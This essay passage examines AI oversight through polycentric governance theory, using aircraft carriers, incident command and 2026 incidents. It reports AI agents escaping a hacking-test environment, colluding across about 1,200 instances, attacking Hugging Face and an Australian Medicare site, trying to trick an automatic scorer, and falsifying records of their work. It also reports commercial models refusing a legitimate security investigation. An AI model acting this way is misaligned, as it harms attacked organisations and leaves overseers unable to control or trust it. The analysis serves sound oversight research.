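Some organisations face this problem every day. In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts of the University of California, Berkeley, studied American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and an electricity company with a nuclear plant. The researchers called these high-reliability organisations because they did dangerous work under time pressure with very few serious accidents.

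An aircraft carrier has a strict hierarchy, but Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts found in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) that senior officers did not make every decision. Aircraft land about a minute apart, which leaves no time to ask permission. Even the most junior sailor on the flight deck has the authority and the duty to stop flight operations immediately if they see a danger. Superiors may criticise the decision later, but they do not punish a sailor for being wrong.

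In *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), La Porte and Paula Consolini described how authority moves as the pace of work changes. In quiet periods, orders pass down the ranks. When work speeds up, the people with the most relevant skill direct it, whatever their rank. In an emergency, everyone takes up a role they have rehearsed. La Porte and Consolini also saw that these organisations cannot depend on trial and error, because a single error could destroy them. Instead, the organisations learn from exercises and from mistakes too small to cause a disaster.

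The carrier's rule is a working example of letting anyone order a short, reversible pause while officers keep control of aircraft launches and the ship's mission.

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that organisations could combine central and local control in this way. He thought people need strict central orders when one failure quickly triggers the next, and freedom to improvise when parts interact in unexpected ways. A system with both features needs both kinds of control at once. The Berkeley group answered that crews switch between the two, but a crew must first recognise which situation it is in.

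In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested the optimistic view against the history of American nuclear weapons. The nuclear command had many back-ups and a fine safety record, but he found a series of dangerous near-accidents, and organisations that had reasons to hide their mistakes instead of learning from them. Nancy Leveson and colleagues added, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), that the organisations in the Berkeley studies used well-understood technology and could usually slow down when conditions became unsafe. The Berkeley group had also studied only organisations with good records, so it could not show which habits had produced those records.

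The main difficulty in applying the example of an aircraft carrier to separate agencies is that a carrier's crew has one commander, one employer and months of training together. Its sailors also know what a danger on deck looks like.

### A temporary commander

American emergency services have a method for coordinating separate organisations. After wildfires in 1970, Californian fire agencies realised that they had obstructed one another with incompatible radios, different terms and unclear lines of command. They developed the incident command system, in which agencies stay independent but accept a temporary hierarchy during an emergency. An incident commander sets the objectives, and others run operations, planning, logistics and finance. If several agencies have legal authority, their leaders can command jointly with one set of objectives. The federal government made the system a national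 standard after the attacks of 2001.

This polycentric system becomes nearly monocentric for a few days or weeks. Before the emergency begins, the agencies agree on who will decide. That is the slowest question to settle, so they need much less time to reach agreement once the threat is growing.

Donald Moynihan's *The Network Governance of Crisis Response* (2009) compares how the system worked in several emergencies. Moynihan found that agencies still disputed who was in charge despite the hierarchy, and that commanders relied on trust as well as formal authority. When an airliner hit the Pentagon on 11 September 2001, the local fire department took command, and federal officials who had trained with its staff accepted this. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, many responders barely knew the system, and different levels of government set up competing command structures.

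Moynihan also studied an outbreak of exotic Newcastle disease, a contagious viral disease that kills poultry, in California in 2002 and 2003. State and federal officials ran a joint command and eradicated the disease in less than a year, after killing more than three million birds. They worked out many of their procedures during the outbreak. This is encouraging, because the threat was spreading and most of the responders had never faced it. But the responders had months to learn, and the virus did not change its behaviour in response to what they did.

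Buck, Trainor and Aguirre were more sceptical in *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS* (2006), which examined search and rescue teams in nine disasters. They concluded that incident command works best when the people using it already form a community and the task is routine for them, and less well when volunteers and improvised groups do much of the work. An attack by a misaligned AI would be far from routine, and the first people to notice it might be a company's engineers, who are not part of any emergency service.

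A temporary commander also centralises control, so an opponent could try to deceive or disable that person just when every agency is waiting for orders. Agencies could reduce this risk by naming deputies in advance and deciding what each agency will do if it loses contact.

### Who found the attack on Hugging Face?

No incident commander was in charge when AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. In July 2026, the agents escaped from a test environment where OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well they could hack. They were trying to pass the test, and nobody had told them to attack another company. OpenAI dates the break-in to 11–13 July.

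Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, when an AI system that sorts its security alerts linked several of them. It removed the intruder, repaired the weaknesses, told law enforcement and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The company could tell that autonomous agents had carried out the attack, but not whose they were.

Hugging Face also used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. The first commercial models it tried refused because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. A company with no alternative to the commercial models would have lost much of this speed when it was most needed.

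OpenAI had received earlier signs. It admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in late May one of its teams saw an agent communicating with others without permission, and instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity in the research environment. Staff traced it to a hacking test but advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Another alert on 5 July led to repairs, and the tests resumed two days later. The leaders handling that response did not know the significance of what the other team had seen in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these events as several warnings that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on.

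These warnings were all inside one company with one chief executive. A single hierarchy can therefore be slow to combine what its members know, just as separate agencies can.

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data, not yet knowing that the intruder was OpenAI's own. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on OpenAI's systems at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents gained administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's research computers.

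The two companies linked the attack to OpenAI's agents on 20 July by comparing evidence. OpenAI's responders had found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files the agents had stored. When they contacted Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of these credentials and had seen the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Until they compared evidence, Hugging Face did not know the source of the attack, and OpenAI knew that its agents had misbehaved but not whom they had attacked. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

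Having a separate centre clearly helped. Hugging Face had dealt with the break-in a week before OpenAI knew where it came from, which is the kind of quick local action in the last row of the race. But Hugging Face could protect only its own systems. The agents kept running, and between 13 and 19 July they turned back to OpenAI's internal network. Only OpenAI, which ran the agents, could stop them, and it was the last to realise what they had done.

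California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November over this and other incidents. According to HCC's *Californie klaagt OpenAI aan na reeks cyberincidenten met AI-agenten* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI did not discover the attack itself and learned of it only after Hugging Face reported the break-in. OpenAI's timeline gives the same order of events, although the company's own alert of 19 July also played a part. No court has tested the state's allegations.

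### What the outside reviewers added

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, 46 days after the break-in began. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, released its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI.

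They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI had described the agents as looking for the answers to their tests, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. This matters for prevention because hiding the answers would not have removed that reason for attacking.

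The reviewers' first visit was meant to last two days. When they reported gaps in the evidence, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a broader set of records. This mutual adjustment between two centres took about two and a half weeks, from 29 July to 16 August.

METR's independence had limits. OpenAI set the dates the reviewers could examine and could remove non-public information from their report, though METR stated that nothing important was removed without an explicit note. METR did not see OpenAI's own report before publication, and the agreed scope did not include checking its claims. The reviewers accepted no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admitted considering that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described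 as often unreliable. In about 7 per cent of the records they evaluated, the agents under investigation had falsified small parts of what they had done.

METR has since asked for outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Inc. Russia reports that in November OpenAI announced a pilot that gives METR and three other organisations access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems, though OpenAI can still withhold material for security or commercial reasons. Standing access could save time, since METR's team first arrived nine days after OpenAI had identified its own agents as the likely attackers.

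### Thirty minutes to decide

OpenAI also changed its rule for stopping a test. It now aims for its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the staff who receive a serious alert cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, the company expects them to pause the activity, so uncertainty is now a reason to stop, as it is under the carrier's rule. On 27 June, by contrast, staff let a run continue after confirming that agents were behaving unexpectedly.

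OpenAI estimates, with the benefit of hindsight, that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A later incident gives some reason for doubt. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes the state's account of a training run on 20 September in which an agent reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened. If that is accurate, almost all of the delay came from the response.

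Other organisations acted without waiting for OpenAI. HCC reports California's claim that agents uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a site for sharing software, and overloaded it. RubyGems's operators temporarily stopped accepting new users. They could do this without knowing who was responsible or asking another body's permission, and they could easily reverse it.

### Eighty-four days before Australia heard

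In another case, the victim did not notice the breach. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, just under 83 days after the breach.

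The Australian government later released almost 100 pages of messages about the case. The table follows the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which uses Australian dates.

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI had recorded it | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | up to 54 |
| Until OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | at least 29 |
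| Until the agency's staff saw the email | 10 to 11 September | 1.5 |
| Until they took the website offline | 11 to 15 September | 4 |
| Until the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute heard | 15 to 19 September | 4 |

The time OpenAI took to detect the breach and its decision to wait account for about 83 of the 89 days between the breach and the website's closure. The email went to a public address for reporting security problems, where staff found it during a daily check. They confirmed the weakness with specialist testers on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, at 5.26 that afternoon, and the website was offline by 6.00.

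Services Australia took that step four days before the prime minister's office knew about the breach. The agency had enough authority to protect its own system, and the public lost only some access to statistics because it acted early. Communication with the rest of the government was slower. The AI Safety Institute, a government body set up earlier that year, heard about the breach only on 19 September, after a minister's representative asked that afternoon whether anyone had contacted it.

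Several Australian bodies had reason to watch for attacks on government websites, but none is known to have detected this one. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would ask why government systems had missed it.

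OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records, and Services Australia rated the impact as low, so the delay seems to have done little harm. But nobody could have known this in June, and an agent trying to stay hidden would have had nearly three months to do so.

Hugging Face's detection of the July attack in America unintentionally helped to reveal the Medicare breach in Australia, which had happened a month earlier. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old training runs, a review it began because of the July attack. This is a benefit of having many centres, although Australia had to wait for OpenAI to pass the information on.

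### From 84 days to 48 hours

Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone. Staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and written to technical contacts instead of ministers. He now thinks it is "better to inform, even with partial information". A warning is usually much less disruptive than closing a system, so a company can reasonably send one on weaker evidence. The company should still state how uncertain it is, so that officials keep taking its warnings seriously.

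OpenAI and its competitors seem to have learned from the case. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports Kwon's claim that OpenAI told New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of its records after the Hugging Face attack and found no similar breaches of Australian government websites. The Australian government is considering a law that would require companies to report such incidents, and OpenAI has said it would welcome one.

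This learning took months rather than decades, but it was possible because the mistakes were survivable. A threat that doubled every week would have grown about 2.5-fold in the nine days between the start of the break-in at Hugging Face and OpenAI's discovery of its own role, and about 4,000-fold in the 84 days before OpenAI told Australia.

The published delays probably make detection look faster than it is. They cover only incidents that somebody found and reported, and California alleges that OpenAI had made public only 27 of more than 80 incidents by the time of the lawsuit. An incident that nobody has found yet has no detection date, so it cannot lengthen the average.

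## Do today's overseers of AI form a polycentric system?

Today's overseers of AI meet only some of the conditions in the theory of polycentric governance. Many bodies were involved in the incidents of 2026, from Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare agency to California's attorney general. Several writers describe AI oversight as polycentric, or want it to be, and claim that it has or would have the advantages the theory describes. Most of them support these claims by citing Elinor Ostrom, whose evidence came from water basins, forests and fisheries.

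### One institution or many?

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used the history of trade and environmental treaties to examine whether a single world body should coordinate AI policy. Trade is highly centralised under the World Trade Organization, while hundreds of separate agreements cover the environment.

A central body can stop treaties from working against one another. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons. These are potent greenhouse gases, so the switch made the goals of climate treaties harder to meet, and no environmental body had the authority to resolve the conflict. Governments took almost 30 years to agree on an amendment that addressed it. When there are many forums, small countries and campaign groups also cannot afford to send people to all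 of them.

On the other hand, large institutions take a long time to build. Governments took three years to negotiate the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which entered into force eight years later. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on a 26 per cent tariff cut. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties needed 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut. A central body may also be too rigid to respond to a problem outside its original mission.

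Cihon and colleagues found arguments for both sides on whether one institution is easier to capture than several. One institution gives lobbyists a single target, and they cite undue corporate influence on the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. But powerful states and companies can send representatives to every forum and weaker ones cannot, so several small institutions may suit the powerful just as well.

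They also argue that redundancy protects a decentralised regime, which would fail as badly as a failed central institution only if all its parts broke down, or failed to innovate, at once. That holds if any one part could do the whole job. But international bodies mostly divide the work, as the American police departments did, so if the body responsible for aviation fails, the one responsible for shipping cannot take over.

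Cihon and colleagues concluded that the design of a central body matters more than the choice to have one, and that a bad design could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". For now, they wanted researchers to monitor whether the existing bodies contradicted each other, coordinated, and filled gaps in the rules. Their evidence is a set of historical examples chosen to illustrate each consideration, so it shows that each of these things can happen, but not how often.

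### What the newer papers rest on

Papers from 2025 and 2026 argue more confidently for the advantages of many centres. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that a networked arrangement may suit AI better than a hierarchy and cites Ostrom's studies of water and fisheries management. It adds that AI's rapid pace is a reason to expect networks to remain the main way of coordinating. Ostrom's cases cannot support that inference, because the groundwater pumpers she studied in Los Angeles had decades to adjust to one another.

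Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, propose treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises. They write that a structure with overlapping authorities "creates resilience through redundancy". They cite Ostrom's 2010 article on climate change and a 2021 work by Dafoe for this claim but do not test it. They also warn that distributed systems "handle systemic shocks poorly", and they make central bodies mainly responsible for stability, such as an oversight office that can compel companies to hand over documents. The two statements can both be true if redundancy covers the failure of a single centre and central authority handles shocks that hit every centre. Redundancy would then not be the main protection against an AI that attacked many centres at once.

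The claim about correlated failure comes from Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), which imagines a superintelligent system with a governing role above human institutions. Rost calls polycentric structures "the strongest structural protection against correlated failure" and cites earlier work on polycentric governance in support. But Rost also argues that if nobody can understand what an AI system is doing, the checks on it weaken together, because each depends on somebody being able to evaluate the system. Ten overseers who all lacked that ability would share one cause of failure, which is a reason to doubt the claim. A central bank, by contrast, can be opaque and still answer to legislators, who can replace its governor, so one check may hold when another fails.

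Harré (2025) says in *From Firms to Computation* that dispersed veto points make a system more resistant to capture. This claim draws on a framework that combines Ostrom's design principles with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that splits a change in average performance into the parts due to competition between groups and within them. The equation adds up these changes regardless of their cause, so it cannot by itself show that an extra veto makes capture harder.

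*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) cites Ostrom for the view that adaptive institutions at several levels often outperform central control. It then simulates how human wellbeing, AI development, governance and conflict affect each other. An index of successful coexistence reached 0.991 with moderate governance, 0.320 with none and 0.352 with too much. After a shock to governance itself, the overgoverned system needed 85 time units to recover, while the moderate one recovered from every shock in less than 8. The simulation represents governance as a single quantity, so its results don't show whether one body or 20 should supply it. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues did model the number of centres, but their simulated centres often exploited their members.

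*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts AI agents by how much governance they share. A single company may control all the agents in a system, or several companies may agree on rules for a shared marketplace. On the open internet there is no central authority, and governance "emerges polycentrically" if at all. With each step towards the open internet, the company that deploys an agent controls less of what can go wrong. The report also identifies gaps that neither single organisations nor voluntary coalitions can close. By Vincent Ostrom's definition, the open internet it describes is closer to fragmentation than to polycentricity, since its agents may share no rules that anybody enforces.

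The claims may still be true, but several recent papers that describe the same advantage are not independent evidence for it, because they draw on the same few works about shared resources and the climate.

### Who can stop a system?

The existing overseers differ greatly in what they can do once they find a problem. The table gives their powers in late 2026.

| Body | Can it stop an AI system? | What else can it do? |
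|---|---|---|
| Developers | Yes, their own, before or after release | Test, monitor and warn others |
| METR and other outside evaluators | No | Report on what developers let them examine |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | Test models that developers provide, and publish results |
| California and Illinois | Only by going to court | Require incident reports (California) and audits (Illinois) |
| European Commission | Yes, on the EU market | Demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines |
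| National governments | Within their territory, where their law allows it | Protect their own systems and warn each other |

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on the providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require the provider to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

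The UK institute has no such powers. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rated six arrangements for governing AI or similar risks on a four-point scale from "strong" to "failing". Rost rated the institute "failing" on the ability to correct or halt a system, because it cannot compel a developer to disclose anything, change a model or delay a release. Developers give it access voluntarily and can stop. A bill to make evaluation compulsory had not passed by early 2026, and a government update in September still listed no such bill.

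On resilience, Rost rated the EU's arrangements "adequate", the UK institute "strained" and the developers' voluntary commitments "failing". The EU earned its rating because it had an AI Office, an advisory board, a scientific panel and national authorities, and one might compensate if another failed. But this redundancy existed largely on paper, since most of these bodies were not yet working and 14 of the 27 member states had named no national authority by the deadline. The ratings are also one person's judgements, made before the Commission gained its enforcement powers.

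American states mainly require companies to report information to them. Rost describes California's law as the first to make developers of the most advanced models report incidents, and notes that it gives the state no authority over releases. The kind of audit Illinois requires can reveal what a company would leave out of its own report, but the auditor still needs someone else to act on any fault it reveals.

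National governments can act quickly on their own territory. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company made ChatGPT unavailable there for about four weeks while it added privacy information and age checks. Other European regulators then set up a joint task force on ChatGPT. This is a good small example of polycentric governance because one centre acted without needing the others' permission, the others responded, and the same data protection law bound them all.

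Even if the Commission withdrew an American model from the EU market, its developer could keep running it in an American data centre. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test environment, not in a product on sale. It is uncertain how far the Commission's powers would reach in such a case, because the AI Act exempts research and testing before release but also expects providers of the most capable models to manage serious risks throughout a model's life. In practice, the developer is often the only body that can quickly stop a model it has not released.

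Oversight therefore has much more redundancy in noticing danger than in stopping it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three outside bodies each miss 20 per cent of dangerous behaviour, independently of one another, and that a warning from any of them reaches the developer. If the developer fails to act in 30 per cent of the cases it is warned about, the behaviour continues in 30.6 per cent of all cases. Adding two more such bodies would reduce this only to 30.0 per cent. Giving one other body the power to switch the system off would reduce it to 9.7 per cent, if that body failed to act as often as the developer but independently of it.

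### Rules, disputes and scale

There are many of these bodies, they are mostly independent in law, and their responsibilities overlap. They also take account of one another, as Anthropic did when it searched its own records after the attack on Hugging Face.

Mutual adjustment can lower standards as well as raise them. Rost points out that when one developer weakens its safety policy, its rivals have a commercial reason to follow. A company in a race may also see no benefit in stopping alone. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

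No single set of rules binds every AI developer. The AI Act comes closest, because it applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. It does not cover a model offered only in China or the United States.

In September 2026, President Trump and six American technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. According to the Associated Press, they agreed to "self-police", and nobody can enforce the accord in court. The overarching rules of a polycentric system have to be enforceable, so the accord does not qualify as a set of such rules. It could still be useful if customers, investors or journalists held the companies to it.

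American developers must obey ordinary American law, and California's suit will help show how well that law deals with harm done by agents. So within the United States, developers, the states and the federal government share rules and courts.

Ostrom's first condition was that a governing body should match the scale of the effects it deals with. The breach of the Medicare website began with a company in California and ended on an Australian government server. California can sue the company and Australia can protect the server, but neither they nor any other existing body has authority over the whole path, which an agent can cross in less than a second.

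The second condition, cooperation that benefits all the units, is partly met. The UK institute gives away its testing software, so other governments can use it no matter what happens to the institute. OpenAI has promised some outside evaluators standing access. An international network of AI safety institutes was set up in 2024 to coordinate testing, but Rost describes it as frayed since the United States withdrew from joint testing. Participants can end most of this cooperation whenever they want.

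Cooperation also requires somebody to collect what the separate bodies learn. Some American courts, for example, use software to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. States choose their tools separately, so a single failure cannot spread to the whole country. But Rost found that no organisation monitors the tools across states or receives standard reports of their errors, so a fault that one state has discovered may go unnoticed in another.

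Vincent Ostrom's third condition was a way to resolve conflicts. In the EU, a company can challenge a Commission fine before the Court of Justice. In the United States, a December 2025 executive order required the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and federal judges decide such cases. These procedures are slow, but both sides have to accept the result.

No such procedure exists between the major powers. If the Commission recalled a model that the American government considered safe, no court would have jurisdiction over both. In September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The two governments' statements used different names for the dialogue. The channel could carry an urgent warning, which might matter a great deal. But it gives no one the authority to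 decide who is right if one government blames the other for an attack, or to make either of them shut down a system.

Today's overseers therefore form something like a polycentric system inside the EU, and a looser one inside the United States. Globally, they are fragmented, with a few useful links between them.

### The climate precedent

Climate governance is the nearest precedent for applying the theory without a world government. In *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change* (2010), Elinor Ostrom argued that people should not wait for a global treaty before cutting emissions. The standard theory of collective action predicts that nobody will make a sacrifice whose benefits mostly go to others. Ostrom replied that many benefits are local. A household that insulates its walls pays less for heating, and a city with fewer cars has cleaner air.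 She expected people acting at several levels to monitor each other, learn what worked and build trust.

She did not present this as a complete solution. In a related 2009 paper for the World Bank, she listed dangers including free riding and "leakage", in which emissions move to places with weaker rules. She mainly asked whether people would act before anyone compelled them. Writers on AI who cite the 2010 article for resilience or redundancy are using it to support a rather different claim.

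In *Emergence of polycentric climate governance and its future prospects* (2015), Andrew Jordan and colleagues found that optimism about new climate initiatives, such as city networks and company pledges, rested on untested assumptions about how these would spread and perform. They thought it was too early to judge whether the optimism was justified.

In *Governing Climate Change* (2018), a book that Jordan edited with Dave Huitema, Harro van Asselt and Johanna Forster, researchers examined five propositions drawn from the theory:

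- Initiatives start locally, through self-organisation.
- The separate units adjust to one another and begin to collaborate.
- Experiments lead to innovation and to learning about what works.
- Trust grows more easily when units can organise themselves.
- Local initiatives work best under overarching rules that set goals or help to resolve conflicts.

The researchers found a lot of activity at many levels. But national governments and international organisations had started or steered much of what looked local, and the effect on emissions was hard to establish. The theory was more useful for describing the growth of climate governance than for showing that it worked.

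*Polycentric Climate Governance* (2024), by Elke Kellner, Stefan Petrovics and Huitema, reviews work on the role of the state, local action, democratic preferences and power, and proposes the same themes for further research. More than a decade after Ostrom's article, researchers were still working out how much the supposedly independent centres depended on governments.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 shows that overarching rules weak enough to attract a powerful country can still fail to keep it. Each country sets its own target and the others review its progress. Cihon and colleagues explain that negotiators kept the legal obligations few so that an American president could join without the Senate's approval. The United States joined, left, rejoined and left again.

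AI also differs from climate change in how partial action helps. Avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same good anywhere, so nine careful countries can make up for some of what a tenth emits. With AI, a single careless developer may be enough to cause a disaster. Suppose that nine developers each have a 1 per cent chance of losing control of a dangerous system in a given year and a tenth has a 20 per cent chance, all independently. The chance that at least one loses control is about 27 per cent. If the nine careful developers halve their risk, that chance falls to about 24 per cent. If only the careless developer halves its risk, the chance falls to about 18 per cent.

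Voluntary efforts by many centres help less with AI than with the climate, because the organisations that volunteer are likely to be the careful ones. Developers also have a weaker local incentive than Ostrom's households. Safety work may protect a company's reputation and help it avoid lawsuits, but a faster rival can take its customers in the meantime.

### Who holds the power?

Tiffany Morrison and colleagues raised a more general objection in *The black box of power in polycentric environmental governance* (2019). They observed that many polycentric systems were struggling to cope with the pace and extent of environmental change, and argued that polycentric theory had neglected power. A system with ten independent centres can look balanced on paper even if two of them make all the important decisions.

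They distinguished three kinds of power. Power by design is the formal authority to make rules. Pragmatic power belongs to those who carry out the rules and can choose how strictly to do so. Framing power is the ability to define what the problem is.

AI developers have a good deal of the last two. They decide which records an invited evaluator may see, and their own policies define which capabilities count as dangerous. Rost reports METR's finding that these policies have no common threshold. When the EU drew up its code of practice for general-purpose models, critics complained that companies had better access to the process than civil society groups did.

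Governments also use framing power. In February 2025, British ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its mission to national security, leaving out bias and discrimination. The number of overseers stayed the same, but one fewer of them dealt with those harms.

Companies and powerful states can also choose which forums to negotiate in. Cihon and colleagues describe how rich countries resisted attempts to deal with intellectual property in a United Nations trade body where developing countries had more influence. The rich countries moved the subject to a specialised agency and later to the World Trade Organization, despite developing countries' protests. Leading AI companies joined the expert group on AI at the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, but did not seem to give United Nations forums the same priority.

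Defenders of the theory can reasonably reply that Vincent Ostrom's version was about power from the beginning, since he took from Madison the idea of setting officials against one another. A central institution would have the same problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which many people propose as a model for AI, inspects nuclear sites for the whole world but relies on the United Nations Security Council to punish violations. The council's five permanent members all have nuclear weapons, and each can veto action against itself or its allies.

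The reply shows that unequal power is a poor argument for replacing many centres with one. Researchers in the field have still largely accepted that they had not studied power well enough, and nothing in the reply shows otherwise. Huitema co-wrote both the criticism and the 2024 review that made power one of its four themes.

Giving overseers more formal authority could offset some of the developers' advantage. METR has access to OpenAI only because OpenAI invites it, but the AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Those experts would have a legal claim to access, and the developer could not withdraw that access after an unwelcome report.
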